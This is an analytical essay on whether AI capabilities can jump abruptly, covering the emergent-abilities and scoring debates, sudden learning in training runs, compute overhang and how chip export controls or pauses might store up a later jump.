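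Yudkowsky does not accept that a bigger brain was enough to produce human intelligence. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so if size had been enough, humans would have appeared much sooner. Most of the difference must lie in how the brain works. But he also argues that improvements in how it works made extra size more valuable. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had brought little benefit, a more efficient brain would have shrunk, but it grew. The parallel claim for AI would be that a developer's better methods make each additional chip more valuable, which is weaker than the claim that more chips alone cause a jump.

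The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the comparison with human evolution in 2018, in a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or building up a culture, so it is unsurprising if small changes to a chimpanzee would make it much better at these things. AI developers do select for usefulness, so in his view it should improve more steadily. AI Impacts' figures fit this argument, since the side features of products jumped far more often than their main functions. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* adds that in other animals almost everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. It attributes the human leap to culture, which let learning pass between generations, and describes this change as a one-off event in evolution.

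In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky answers that humans weren't selected for building reactors either. Brains shaped by chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. He concludes that some small design changes must open up many abilities at once, whatever the selection was for, and that AI developers could stumble on one. He also argues that a system with 95% of the necessary technology may have less than a tenth of the effect. He notes that the Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but that these were not aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of its speed.

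Christiano's reply also depends on developers noticing large gains, but they have missed some very large ones. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, most of the field dismissed neural networks, the basis of nearly all AI today. If compute multiplies the value of a good idea, then an idea found late, when researchers have far more compute, produces a bigger jump than it would have earlier. This seems the most plausible way to get from the chimpanzee comparison to premise 1. In this case the missed idea causes the jump and the chips make it bigger, and nobody selling chips can know whether such an idea remains to be found.

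### Catch-up after a period of restraint

A developer held back for years by export controls might also leap forward once it could buy chips freely. AI Impacts' jumps are no guide to this, because its method subtracts the years that have passed. A technology that makes no progress for a century and then catches up with its earlier trend all at once scores zero.

In a separate search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for that pattern of steady growth, a pause with an outside cause, and a rapid return to the old trend, land speed records came closest. The Second World War stopped record attempts in 1939, and apart from a new record in 1947, little happened until 1963. Meanwhile, air forces had developed the jet engine, which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958. A jet-powered car first took the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years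 before stalling again just short of the old trend. Few people were spending money on record-breaking cars, and in a field that mattered more, someone would probably have obtained a jet engine sooner.

Navies are a less clear case. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warship building until the end of 1936, and by one set of figures the US Navy's tonnage then grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. But those figures are unreliable, with some off by a factor of ten, and they show no similar surge for most other great powers. The United States was also at war, so it would have built many warships with or without a treaty.

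Nuclear testing may be a better counterexample. The Soviet Union broke a three-year voluntary moratorium in September 1961, and 1962 had 178 test explosions, the most of any year. But *The rise and fall of nuclear weapons testing* (2026) attributes the rush partly to the test ban that both sides expected to follow. The weapons also need not have improved as fast as the number of tests grew.

So catch-up appears to be uncommon, though few outside restraints on important technologies have ended cleanly enough to test the idea. Likely reasons are that governments seldom lift a ban completely, that investors and skilled people leave a field they expect to stay restricted, and that a vital component improves more slowly if the restricted industry was its main customer.

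Only the first of these fits chip controls well, since the January 2026 rule made H200 sales possible but still blocked faster chips. Chinese laboratories have kept training models under the controls, so their researchers and investors have not left, and customers elsewhere keep paying Nvidia to design better chips. A Chinese developer that suddenly gained access to those chips would be more prepared to use them than most industries are when a ban ends.

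## Whether abilities appear abruptly as models grow

AI developers can train one model design at a range of sizes and give every version the same test to see whether abilities appear abruptly. Pretraining loss falls smoothly as models grow, as the scaling laws describe, but scores on some tasks stay at the level of guessing through several sizes and then climb steeply.

A model's loss can fall smoothly even while an ability appears abruptly, because the loss is an average over every token in a huge body of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit that a model can predict only by doing a sum. Guessing among the ten digits gives a loss of 2.3 on that token. If the model learns to add, that loss drops close to zero, but the average loss falls by only about 0.00002. With an average near 2, that change is too small to notice on the loss curve.

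### The original claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA did so at about 10^23 FLOP.

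A model can score above chance on a task and still fail it most of the time. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that scores on three-digit addition alone were 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Most of the improvement therefore came after the threshold that Wei and colleagues report, and it took about 13 times as much compute.

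Better evidence for premise 1 comes from Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault and suggested trying a different one. Google later trained PaLM without the suggested changes but with about eight times as much compute. PaLM beat chance, so even GPT-3's developers had misjudged what more compute would do.

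But the amount of compute needed for an ability can change. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored close to chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance despite being trained with less compute than either. They think better training data may be the reason. A government that withheld chips to keep a buyer below the compute needed for an ability would therefore have to expect that amount to fall.

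### The objection about scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation for most of these jumps. Suppose that the probability p of getting a single token right improves smoothly as models grow. A benchmark that gives credit only for a perfect answer of L tokens will then report a score of roughly p^L, if errors on different tokens are independent. (They aren't quite, as the researchers admit.) For an answer of ten tokens:

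| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Steady improvement can look abrupt on a test that gives no partial credit. Suppose each answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.8, it gets three more tokens right on average, and its score rises from 0.1% to 11%. If that chance then rises to 0.99, the model gets about two more tokens right, and its score rises to 90%. A small test makes the change look even more sudden, because a model with a true score of 0.1% will usually get zero on a hundred questions.

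The addition scores show a similar pattern when converted to accuracy per digit. If each answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right or wrong independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% mean that it got about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. Accuracy per digit therefore rose quickly but without a sudden jump, by roughly 20 percentage points for the first doubling in model size and 13 points for each doubling after that.

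Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by rescoring GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems, counting the wrong tokens instead of marking each whole answer right or wrong. Under this scoring, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used a much larger set of questions, even the smallest version they tested scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that supplied many of the original cases, appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first.

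Researchers have deliberately produced apparent jumps by changing how they score models. Image classifiers that improved smoothly with size seemed to improve suddenly when they got credit only for labelling several images in a row correctly.

Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported Schaeffer as saying that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models. Schaeffer and colleagues make a weaker claim in the paper, that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages", so others may be real.

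At least one well-known jump still appears when performance is scored differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examines MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a Chinese counterpart. It measures accuracy, the probability a model gives to the right option, and the squared error of the model's probabilities. All three began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers still cannot say which of the others reflect a real change inside the model.

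### When only a complete answer counts

Changing how a test is scored doesn't change what a model can do. An attack on a computer network that needs ten correct steps fails if one of them is wrong, and a proof with a false step is invalid. The all-or-nothing score therefore matters to someone worried about a working exploit, whatever the shape of the partial-credit curve.

The partial-credit curve is still useful as a warning. Anyone who had watched accuracy per token rise from 0.8 to 0.9 could have expected the 90% success rate that followed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that this may not help much in practice, because researchers tend to find the smooth measure only after the jump has surprised them. Some tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests, have no obvious smooth measure. The same seems true of exploits. One could count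 the steps a model completes, but researchers may not know which steps matter until a model has succeeded.

Repeated attempts make the threshold less sharp. If a model produces a perfect answer 11% of the time, twenty independent attempts will include at least one perfect answer about 90% of the time. If a program can check the answers, as it can for a formal proof or for an exploit tried on a copy of the target, the owner can keep the one that works. Using twenty times the compute to run the model then increases the chance of success as much as raising its accuracy per token from 0.8 to 0.99. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems, so the gain is smaller. A failed attempt against a live system may also alert the defenders.

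This lets evaluators anticipate some abilities. If they let the model try a task a thousand times, they will detect even a success rate too low to matter today.

### Many small skills

The scoring objection rests on the assumption that the underlying ability improves smoothly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose instead that models learn a very large number of small skills, each abruptly, and that the overall loss looks smooth only because it adds up the effects of all of them.

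"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" ranks skills by how often each one helps to predict text, and assumes that a model learns them in that order. It also assumes a power law, in which the skill ranked k helps on a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+α). After a model has learned n skills, the loss that further training can remove is then proportional to 1/n^α. Each new skill reduces the total loss slightly, and later skills reduce it less because they help on fewer tokens.

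To show that this could happen, they built an artificial task out of 500 puzzles. Each puzzle asks whether three specific bits in a string of 100 add up to an odd or an even number, and some puzzles come up much more often than others. Networks that were too small or had too little data learned nothing about a given puzzle, while those above the threshold solved it. The average loss over all 500 still fell along a smooth power law. This shows only that the mechanism is possible, because the researchers built the separate skills into the data.

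The pattern is less clear in ordinary text. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of openly available language models of different sizes trained on the same text. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it fell across several sizes. They take this to mean that predicting most tokens depends on many skills. They call the existence of discrete skills their riskiest assumption and concede that it may be false. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends their theory and suggests that networks learn skills gradually and in parallel.

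If the theory is roughly right, an outsider can infer little about a model's new skills from its loss. Suppose that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, and that a developer splits ten times the compute evenly between a larger model and more data. The model becomes about three times as large and learns about three times as many skills. With the value of α that Michaud and colleagues measured for Pythia, 0.083, the removable part of the loss falls by only about 9%. Ordinary text seldom calls for the new skills, but some could still be important, such as one used for a step in building a weapon.

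The theory also predicts that performance will improve suddenly on tasks that depend on a single skill or on several skills with similar ranks, and gradually on tasks whose skills are spread widely across the ranking.

### Watching abilities appear during training

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for jumps in capability within single training runs. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size that had different random starting values (seeds). Each run lasted 143,000 steps and had 154 saved copies of the model, most of them 1,000 steps apart.

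The researchers gave the model simple tasks, such as finishing the repetition of a string of numbers, completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right person from two named in a sentence. For each task, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to the one correct next token.

This design avoids the scoring problem because the answer is a single token and its probability can take any value between 0 and 1. Even so, the probability stayed very low for part of the run and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, usually within less than 1% of training.

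When this happened depended partly on luck. On the number-repetition task, some runs of the smaller models never succeeded, while others of the same size did. All ten runs at 160 million parameters succeeded, as did all ten at 410 million. Larger models tended to learn earlier, but runs of the same size learned at very different times.

The cause appears to lie in the models' attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. To repeat a string, one head has to attend to the previous token, and another has to find where that token appeared before and copy what came next. These attention patterns are sparse, meaning that only a few earlier tokens matter. The relevant heads had sparse patterns in the copies saved just after a jump, whereas just before it their attention was spread almost evenly.

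To test whether the attention patterns caused the jump, the researchers took the last copy of the model from before it and replaced only the patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the next copy. This recovered most of the later performance, and replacing more heads had a stronger effect. The earlier copy therefore already had the other components needed for the task and lacked only the ability to attend to the right parts of the input.

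The intervention shows less about the earlier part of training, when other things may have held the model back. The altered model was at most 1,000 steps from succeeding by itself, and the heads were chosen because they had the largest effect on the example being tested.

Krakauer and colleagues object to calling a jump in a benchmark score "emergence". They would reserve the word for cases where a network forms a new and simpler internal representation of a problem. The attention patterns fit that description much better than a benchmark curve does.

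Baherwani and colleagues then trained small models on artificial puzzles whose correct attention pattern they knew. In one, the model saw 16 bits and had to predict 16 more, each from three of the first 16. Its loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly each time it learned which positions to attend to for one more bit. When the researchers guided its attention towards the correct positions, it learned smoothly and almost at once. In another puzzle, lengthening the input stopped all progress for 10,000 steps, even though the rule was no harder, and the same guidance removed the delay.

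Along with more compute, some changes to the models' design helped. Models of the same width learned the 16-bit puzzle faster when that width was divided among more attention heads. A different design, MLP-Mixer, learned it about ten times as fast as the standard one but did worse on the other puzzle.

This evidence is limited because these Pythia models are small. Training the largest of them took roughly 7 × 10^20 FLOP, and a run on 100,000 H100s for 90 days would use about 400,000 times as much. Finishing a numbered list is also much simpler than breaking into a network, and the researchers leave open whether more sophisticated abilities arise in the same way.

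### Luck between training runs

Researchers who plot scores against size usually train one model at each size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add, using 200 random seeds at each size. The training problems had numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test problems had 40-digit numbers.

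At many model sizes, the training runs split into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between. The split remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of error. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. Someone who trained only one model at each size could see either gradual improvement or a sudden jump on the same task, depending on the random seeds.

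Models with too few layers or heads still never succeeded. Successful runs appeared suddenly once models passed the minimum size, but most runs did not succeed until models were well past it, so a jump in a typical model can come long after the ability first becomes possible.

This matters for large models because training one is too expensive to repeat many times. If a leading model lacks a dangerous ability, that is only weak evidence that it had too little compute, since another training run of the same size might have produced a model with the ability. More chips would let a buyer do larger training runs and more of them.

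### One surprise or many at once

Premise 1 therefore has fair support for a single ability, at least in small models. A jump in general capability would require many abilities to appear at the same level of compute, and most of the evidence suggests that they don't. Baherwani and colleagues found that models suddenly learned even different examples of the same copying task at different times. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) divided the loss among groups of similar examples and found sudden improvements throughout training that didn't show in the overall loss curve.

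If abilities appear abruptly but at unrelated times, the jumps average out and the total grows steadily. For example, if 1,000 abilities were each equally likely to appear at any point as compute grew a hundredfold, each doubling of compute would add roughly 150 of them, and chance would typically change that number by only a dozen or so. The total would be easy to predict, even though nobody could say which abilities would come next. Increasing compute tenfold in one step would add roughly 500 abilities at once, but a gradual tenfold increase would add the same number.

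The averaging fails if many abilities depend on the same skill and the model lacks it. MMLU seems to be an example. Wei and colleagues report that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing on average across its 57 subjects, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. Those models are unlikely to have learned law, history and mathematics all at once. Zhao and colleagues attribute the sudden rise to learning the multiple-choice format. They scrambled part of a small version of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, in 80 different ways and retrained each result on a mixture of news text and exam questions. With the right mixture, some of the retrained models scored near zero because they did not give valid answers, while others did and scored at least as well as guessing. A larger version of Qwen2.5 learned the format every time.

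So one small skill can change the scores in 57 subjects. The knowledge had presumably built up gradually beforehand, and a tester who asked the questions differently might have found it.

BERT, a Google language model from 2018, offers a hint that several real breakthroughs can happen at once. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports that BERT suddenly improved at predicting words from both short and long stretches of context, apparently at the same time. In a version trained to avoid a particular attention structure at first, the improvements came one after another. But the researchers saved copies of the ordinary model less often at that stage, which may have made separate improvements look simultaneous.

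Performance on many long tasks can also improve at once, because they all depend on reliability. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 100-step task about 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it will succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. If reliability improves across all subjects, 100-step tasks in every subject will go from almost always failing to usually succeeding over the same range of compute. This would look like a broad jump to an employer or a victim of hacking. But models would have become reliable at ten-step tasks well before then, so anyone testing them on tasks of different lengths would expect the jump.

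The hardest case to foresee is a *scale-dependent method*, a training method whose benefit is small at low compute and grows with compute. One example is teaching models to follow written instructions. Wei and colleagues report that this made models trained with 7 × 10^21 FLOP or less perform worse on new tasks, and improved them only at about 10^23 FLOP. A laboratory that tried it only on small models would have given it up. The benefit was broad because the method applied to many tasks. Other researchers soon made it work on a model with 11 billion parameters, about a sixth of the size at which it had first succeeded, so the advantage of having more compute did not last long.

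A single unexpected ability may be enough for premise 3 if it is dangerous by itself. Hacking depends on many skills, so by Michaud and colleagues' reasoning it should improve gradually. But a complete attack needs all of those skills. If there were ten, a model with nine would fail every test of a complete attack until it gained the last one. Testing the skills separately would show how close the model was, if the testers had access to it and knew which skills to test.

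## What happens when unused computing power is put to work at once

Developers can also gain capability quickly without discovering anything, by using compute that they have not yet put into training. A state in which they could do this is called *compute overhang*. Both sides of the dispute over chip sales appeal to it. Supporters of restrictions can point to it as a way for premise 1 to come true, while opponents object that a ban only builds up an overhang, which would cause a jump when the ban ends.

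### How an overhang builds up

Suppose a law limits a laboratory's training runs to 10^25 FLOP for two years. Meanwhile, its stock of chips grows fourfold a year and its methods improve sixfold a year, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. Without the law, its effective compute would have grown 24-fold a year, or 576-fold in two years. Better methods still provide a 36-fold gain while the limit is in force. The remaining factor of 16 comes in one step after the law ends, when the laboratory's next run can use 16 times as much compute. At a growth rate of 24-fold a year, that step equals ten or eleven months of progress.

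The step is larger if a rule also keeps new methods out of use. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use pretraining loss to set shared safety standards, and suggested limits that no developer would cross until people could understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, support the proposal but argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies would keep discovering methods they could not yet use. If a limit of this kind covered capability in general, a laboratory that dropped it after two years could get nearly the whole 576-fold gain at once. Pachocki's version would hold back somewhat less of the gain, because reinforcement learning could continue. Unused methods can also leak, and a rival that never accepted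 the limit could use them immediately.

Some people use "overhang" for the gap between the computing power needed to train a model and the computing power needed to run it. A commenter under AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4 could run on about eight GPUs. If training it took 25,000, as CSIS says, the same cluster could run about 3,000 copies once training finished. Running more copies would not make each one more capable, but 3,000 could search for software flaws at the same time.

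### Tenfold compute in years of progress

An increase in compute can be measured by how many years of normal efficiency gains would have the same effect. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, ten times the compute is worth about 1.3 years of progress (log 10 / log 6). A ten-year jump would take about 60 million times the compute (6^10). Starting from a run on 100,000 H100s, that would be six trillion H100s, or about 750 for every person alive. Ten years was the smallest jump that AI Impacts counted in other technologies, so at this rate chips alone could not produce one.

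This calculation assumes that the laboratory's compute would otherwise have stayed the same, but most laboratories' compute was already growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has risen 4.1-fold a year. Combined with sixfold yearly efficiency gains, this means effective compute grows about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute equals less than nine months of progress from both sources, and a ten-year jump would need about 80 trillion times the compute.

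The result is almost the same on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built. Ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units on that scale, and the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, so the increase equals about eight and a half months of progress.

If export controls had frozen a buyer's compute, the buyer would gain 1.3 years on its own earlier trend, compared with about 0.7 years if its compute had been growing at the usual rate.

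The sixfold rate is very uncertain. To estimate it, Ho and colleagues needed to know how much capability rises with compute when methods stay the same, but they had enough data for only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. One family implied a yearly efficiency gain of about fourfold and another about twentyfold, and the full range ran from no gain to fiftyfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, argues that the core learning algorithm has improved by only about 30% a year since 2018, apart from the adoption of the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. That figure leaves out better training data, which the essay describes as important.

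| Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of tenfold compute, in years of efficiency progress | Value in years of total progress, if compute normally grows 4.1-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3-fold | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| 4-fold | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 20-fold | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The middle column varies widely because the slower a field moves, the more years of progress a given gain equals. The right-hand column varies much less. It can never exceed about 1.6 years, because compute growing 4.1-fold a year would increase tenfold in that time even if methods did not improve. A reader can therefore estimate fairly well how far ahead of schedule a shipment of chips would put a growing laboratory without first determining how fast methods improve.

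All these calculations assume the laboratory puts the extra compute into a single training run and uses it as efficiently as it used the old compute. They also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test this last assumption.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested this on the largest change of method in the history of language models, the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The LSTM, a network that reads text one token after another, was the standard design before 2017. The researchers trained both designs at a range of small sizes and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss.

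The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the fitted curves gave a gap of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and, even for an early version of the transformer, 352-fold at 2023 levels. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent method, as is teaching models to follow written instructions.

The benefit of most other improvements did not depend on scale. When the researchers removed the later refinements from a modern transformer, it lost about the same proportion of efficiency at every size they tested. Of the total efficiency gain they examined up to 2023, they attribute 88%, measured logarithmically, to two scale-dependent changes: the transformer and a correction in how developers divide compute between model size and data.

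The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, so the figure for 2023 is a long extrapolation. The figure is also sensitive to the curve fitted to the LSTM's results. Few researchers have looked for the best way to train a large LSTM, and a better method might narrow the gap.

If the extrapolation is roughly right, an idea produces a larger jump when people find it late. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the transformer was worth about 2.4 years of progress at 2017's compute levels, and it would have been worth about 3.3 years if nobody had thought of it until 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gave a lower estimate, a sevenfold gain, which equalled nearly two years of progress at the slower pace it measured. It warned that this could be an underestimate if the transformer also made extra compute more useful, as Gundlach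 and colleagues later found it did.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network on each token. The design might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. If the advantage grows evenly in between, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 1.3. A tenfold increase then has the effect of a 13-fold increase, equivalent to 1.4 years of efficiency progress instead of 1.3.

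One such method hardly changes the answer, but several might. With five methods as good as Davidson's example, ten times the compute would have the same effect as 36 times, equal to two years of progress. That estimate is probably too high, because improvements overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested one by one, the total gain was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

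Davidson thinks the effect is small in ordinary development, where each training run is only a few times larger than the last. In another invented example, a company's new methods reduce the computing power needed by a factor of 2.5 at last year's scale and by a factor of a little over 3 at this year's scale, which is three times as large. A laboratory that skipped several such increases in scale would get several years of these small gains at once.

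Because some methods save more compute at larger scale, the sixfold rate is also partly a product of growing compute. Suppose developers had adopted the transformer in 2018 and invented nothing afterwards. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that their measured efficiency would still have risen every year, because larger runs gained more from the transformer. A laboratory whose runs stayed small would miss that part of the yearly gain until it scaled up. In the two-year example above, its methods would have delivered less than 36-fold during the limit, and the final step would have been larger than 16-fold. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025, which may be a recent case of such gains arriving together.

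### What slows a jump

Compute takes time to install. Epoch AI estimated how long developers wait between planning a project and using the result, at roughly 2025 prices. Renting up to $30 million of compute takes almost no time, and buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year. A $3 billion project usually needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years, and one costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three. A project of around $300 billion needs a new chip factory and takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait and brings roughly a year's worth of progress.

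Some developers move faster. xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. An export licence can remove the wait for chips, but the buyer still needs a building and a power supply. The quickest jump would therefore come from a buyer that already had data centres and lacked only the chips.

A shortage of training text can also limit a jump. By DeepMind's formula, ten times the compute lowers Chinchilla's loss from 1.94 to 1.86 only if the developer also finds about three times as much text. If the developer instead uses all the new compute to train a larger model on the same text, the loss falls only to 1.89. Even an infinitely large model trained on that text would not get below 1.85, which a developer with enough text could reach with about 16 times Chinchilla's compute. In practice, developers can partly ease this limit by paying experts to write new material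 and using existing models to generate more, though both take time and money.

A much larger run may also go wrong. AI Impacts expects that a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the laboratory had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. For example, a scaling law from 2020, fitted to small runs, led developers to use too little data for the size of their models. This mistake wasted little compute in small runs but more in large ones. DeepMind corrected it in 2022, and Gundlach and colleagues studied the correction. At the compute levels of 2023, a laboratory still following the old law would have needed about 3.7 times as much compute for the same result. A laboratory that jumped straight from small runs to a huge one could therefore have wasted nearly three-quarters of its compute.

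Investors also slow the growth of computing power. The hardware for the second phase of Colossus cost nearly $10 billion, so a thousandfold increase would cost about $10 trillion. Epoch AI expects investors to fund tenfold increases instead and to check the returns after each one. It notes that investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief in early 2024 when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion. This constraint is weaker for state projects, because a government that wanted AI for strategic reasons might not wait for returns.

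### When methods slow down too

A large overhang also requires methods to keep improving while training runs stay small, and they may not. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that researchers can improve methods only as fast as their compute lets them run experiments. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

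Y is the *time horizon*, the length of the software tasks that an AI system completes successfully 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a person. A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent β allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. The time horizon and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, and the researchers show that the two growth rates must then be proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

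The researchers checked one prediction on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Within each family, the time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, over about four orders of magnitude. The trend flattened somewhat at the top of the range, and the researchers do not call the evidence decisive.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its spending, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them would happen after compute growth slows.

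Their figures also imply that using ten times the training compute, with no change in methods, would roughly triple the time horizon, the equivalent of about eleven months of progress at the old pace.

The model assumes that AI systems will not take over the research and quickly improve methods on a fixed number of chips. If the model is otherwise right, a laboratory short of compute has fewer new methods ready for a large run. Gundlach and colleagues add that such a laboratory may not recognise the best ones, since a method whose benefits depend on scale can look useless in a small experiment.

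Both arguments are stronger for a worldwide limit than for a ban on sales to one country. The American controls restrict chips but not published research. A Chinese laboratory can still read about methods that others have tested at scale, so its methods may not fall as far behind as its compute does.

### Whether a chip ban stores up a later jump

AI Impacts argues that a limit on training compute leads to a later burst of progress only if the limit ends suddenly or developers suddenly find a way around it, and only if they can then make up most of the progress they missed. Its argument is about caps on the size of training runs, and it says that overhang clearly doesn't arise from some other policies, such as making compute more expensive. A chip ban has features of both a cap and a price increase.

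In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how much time a laboratory could recover after a cap. The laboratory needs 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Its compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. If it stops capability research for the first twelve months while its chips accumulate, then returns to its usual division of compute, by Gan's equations it reaches the more advanced AI about 23 months after the start. The research itself takes 11 months instead of 18, so the laboratory makes up seven of the twelve months it lost.

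That recovery depends entirely on the chips that piled up during the pause. If its compute had stayed the same for those twelve months, the laboratory would restart at its old pace and finish after 30 months, a year late. A chip ban is closer to this second case. A laboratory under a training cap owns the chips it isn't using, but a buyer under a ban doesn't have the chips it would have bought, because they are in someone else's data centre or don't exist.

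Recent forecasts for Anthropic support the same conclusion. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that the company delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Research continued during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. By the model's estimate, the company makes up about 94% of the lost time.

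The same group estimates that limits on research compute would delay developers far longer. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the share of compute companies spend on making AI more capable would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. These figures come from one group's model and depend on its assumptions about how AI speeds up research. The effect of a chip ban should be closer to that of the 15% cap than to the six-week delay, because a ban reduces the buyer's compute for experiments as well as for the final training run.

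The American ban could plausibly end suddenly, since Washington reversed its halt on H20 sales within about three months in 2025. But deliveries would take longer than the change in the law, and the bureau approved H200 applications over several months. If Washington lifted every limit and a buyer's compute rose tenfold over the next year, on top of its normal growth, the buyer would make about 1.7 years of progress in that year. That is markedly faster, but other governments would have some time to notice.

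Leaks usually reduce an overhang, because a laboratory that trains on smuggled or rented chips throughout a ban has less to gain when the ban ends. Rented compute is the exception, since the chips are already running and a new customer can use them at once. If a hidden rental on the scale of Megaspeed's business were switched to a single large training run, it would come closer to a sudden jump than any shipment of chips could.

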